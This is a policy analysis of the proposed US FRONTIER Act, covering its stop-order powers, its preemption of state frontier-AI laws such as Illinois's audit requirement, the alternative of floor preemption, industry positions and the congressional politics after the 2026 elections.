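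If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could also order its developer to stop training it, releasing it or using it internally, a power with no equivalent in the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day for each violation, and a person who willfully disobeyed could go to prison.

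### What section 9(b) would preempt

Section 9(b) would bar state and local governments from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how a company handles those risks, or reports of safety incidents. The summary from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the section's targets.

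Section 9(c) contains the savings clauses. States could still:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers
- regulate the businesses and people who use AI, as long as they put no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models
- protect minors from harm by AI systems, including through age checks and parental controls
- control how state agencies buy and use AI

Adam's Law would be much safer under this text than under the June draft. Colorado's notices after automated decisions would probably survive as well, and so would California's training data law, because section 9(b) covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk.

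Whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers are not among the preempted subjects either. The bill has no whistleblower provisions of its own, and ARI, an advocacy group for AI safeguards, complained in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* that employees would have no route for reporting violations of the federal rules. The protections in California, Illinois and Connecticut would help employees who work there, but not those in most other states.

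The bill covers a narrower subject than the June draft, but section 9 has no end date, while the draft's ban on state laws would have expired after three years. A state that disliked the federal rules in 2035 would have to persuade Congress to change them.

Its definition of a developer is also broader than the federal duties require, because it includes anyone who builds or trains an AI model, with no minimum of computing power. Suppose a company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train a protein-design model that could help someone make a toxin. The FRONTIER Act would not make the company publish or report anything about the model, but section 9(b) would still stop California from requiring a report about its catastrophic risks. Congress could fix this by limiting preemption to the developers that it regulates.

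The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean duties that a state adopts after Congress acts, in which case California could keep enforcing SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors clearly intend to displace existing state laws, and the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them supports the second reading. But courts rely mainly on a statute's words, so a summary from one sponsor's office would not settle the question.

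### The argument over the narrower bill

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for frontier AI. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, he argues that technical standards written into a statute would go out of date, while licensed assessors can change their methods as models improve. This is an advantage over the state laws, which largely let a company set its own standard, but it depends on whether there are enough independent and competent assessors. The bill's drafters evidently had doubts, because they ask Congress's auditing office to report every year on the size of the assessor market and its independence from the industry.

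Some critics of the June draft came to support the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, said the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should inspire confidence", in comments collected by Capitol Releases. ARI's president, Brad Carson, welcomed some of the changes but still objected to the preemption clause. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass the current Congress.

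The strongest argument for the bill is that the largest developers would face closer inspection than any state now requires, and the government could stop a dangerous model. The argument against it is that states would have limited options if federal officials enforced it weakly. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law for up to $1 million per violation per day, but if a case concerned the rules on independent assessments, the U.S. Attorney General could halt it by filing a federal case over the same conduct. States also couldn't write stricter audit rules if the federal ones were weak.

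### Would Illinois's audit survive?

After the election Trahan moved away from the preemption she had negotiated with Obernolte. On November 19 she released an outline for federal legislation that called for floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The form of preemption could determine whether Illinois can require its yearly audit, which starts in 2028.

Suppose Congress had passed each version on January 1, 2027:

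| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | A federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Illinois enforce its audit rule? | Mostly not until January 1, 2030 | Almost certainly not | Yes, if the rule is at least as protective as the federal one |
| What would the federal audit examine? | Compliance and adequacy, every six months | Compliance every year; adequacy too for very large developers | Whatever Congress sets as the minimum |
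| Could Illinois go further later? | Yes, after three years | Not on audits | Yes |

Under the June draft, the Illinois auditor could not have checked how a company tested a model before release, because the draft expressly treated such testing as development. Illinois might have argued that it could still audit a company's conduct after release, such as its incident reporting. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded more cautiously that the draft "could preempt" the three state frontier laws. At worst, Illinois would have lost its 2028 and 2029 audits and could have begun auditing after that.

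Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act mentions audits explicitly, so the result is clearer. Illinois's best argument would be that its audit requirement isn't "new", because its governor signed the law in July 2026. A company would answer that the law required no audits before 2028. The company would probably win, given what the sponsors intended.

Losing the Illinois rule would not always weaken oversight. The Illinois auditor can check only whether a company kept to its own safety limits, while the federal assessor of a very large company would also have to check whether those limits were safe. But a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and only $800 million in AI spending over three years would need an audit only under the Illinois rule, so Section 9(b) would leave it with none.

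If Congress set a minimum standard that states could exceed, Illinois's audit rule could stand, but the state might not need it. Illinois law lets a company comply with a federal standard instead of the whole state act if that standard also requires independent audits, so companies could probably choose the federal audit if Congress required one. Illinois legislators would have to amend the law to require both.

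### Who decides that a state law is more protective?

A federal floor is easy to apply when a rule has one number. If federal law required incident reports within 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter, and a state deadline of 30 days would be weaker. Audits are harder to compare. Illinois allows any qualified auditor without a conflict of interest, and its audits check only compliance. A federal rule might require auditors to be licensed and to judge adequacy, but require less public disclosure. Whether Illinois's rule was "more protective" would depend on which of these features mattered most.

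Congress would also have to say whether officials should compare laws as a whole or one rule at a time. Comparing whole laws could let a state keep a weak audit rule because its reporting rule was strong. If officials compared individual rules instead, a company might have to follow the strictest part of each state's law, the patchwork that supporters of preemption complain about.

Older federal laws differ on who decides how a state's protections compare with federal ones. Under the Clean Air Act, California determines whether its vehicle standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal standards. The Environmental Protection Agency can refuse to permit California's standards if that finding is arbitrary, or for certain other reasons. Under a 1999 law on financial privacy, a federal agency determines whether a state's protection is greater. Where Congress names no one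 to decide, companies and states argue the question in court.

If states decided whether their own laws were more protective than the federal one, companies would fear that every state would say yes. The Commerce Department, which had been told to list "onerous" state laws, might find very few of them protective, and a later administration could reverse its decisions. Judges would be more independent, but a ruling could take years, and until then companies would not know which law to follow. Congress could reduce the problem by listing in the statute what counts as stricter, such as a shorter deadline, a lower revenue threshold or more frequent audits. The list could not cover everything, because states will regulate dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

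### What the companies want

Large AI companies generally want a national law, but they disagree about what it should contain. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon, applauded the White House framework, which would preempt state laws and impose few new duties. In June, OpenAI proposed making the main state rules on frontier models federal and then overriding the states, which is close to what Obernolte and Trahan drafted. Anthropic wanted courts to read any override narrowly and to decide doubtful cases in the states' favor.

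Groups that agreed on the need for one national standard still disagreed about the June draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry groups among the draft's opponents, along with labor and civil society groups. For a company that already follows California's law, the cost of a federal law depends more on its audits and penalties than on having one set of rules.

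Companies and investors also paid for campaigns. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures are early commitments and do not show what either side had spent by the election.

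According to Transformer's November 2026 analysis *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's heavy spending therefore did not buy it a friendlier Congress, but the results do not show that voters rejected its candidates because of AI.

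### What polls can say about preemption

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a view held by 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

This is poor evidence about preemption because respondents were not asked which level of government should act. Someone who thinks the government has done too little could want states to pass stronger laws or Congress to replace state laws with a strong national one. Quinnipiac's March question about whether government should do more has the same limitation.

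The answers to a poll that did ask would depend heavily on its wording. More people would probably support "one national standard" than "stopping your state from enforcing its AI laws", although the same bill could do both. A fair question would tell people what the federal rules require and whether states could go further. The Annenberg result suggests that an override with no federal rules, like the 2025 moratorium, would be hard to defend to voters of either party.

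### A Democratic Congress and the president's veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that AI was rarely the main campaign issue, but that the result may matter a great deal for AI policy. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue and thinks a federal standard has become possible.

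The change of control matters most because it changes who decides which bills get a vote. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee, which he used in 2025 to push the moratorium. His likely successor is Cantwell, who led the effort to remove the moratorium. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their AI framework would probably replace Trahan's deal with Obernolte as the basis for a federal law. Trahan's November outline fits that prediction.

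But Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and Democrats would need Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override him. A bill that set federal minimums and left stricter state laws in force would give him much less than he asked for in March. He might still sign one if it contained something he wanted more, such as limits on developers' liability. Democrats can now block any bill that overrides the states. If neither side compromises, the state laws stay in force.

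### The last weeks of the old Congress

Supporters of preemption have until January 3, 2027, to pass a bill while Republicans control Congress. Their main chance in the Senate has been a negotiation among Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the terms. The draft would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones.

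Klobuchar's support matters because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and Republicans hold only 53 seats. She insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators were still arguing about who would run the tests. Cruz had canceled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

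The House also stalled. In mid-September some Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). As of that month, the FRONTIER Act had not moved since the House sent it to two committees at its introduction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Neither the House bill nor the Senate draft appears to have reached a floor vote by early December. Republican leaders could still attach preemption to a bill Congress has to pass, as they tried with the defense bill in 2025, but Democrats have less reason to accept it now that they are about to take control. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass by January 3, it expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Democratic House.
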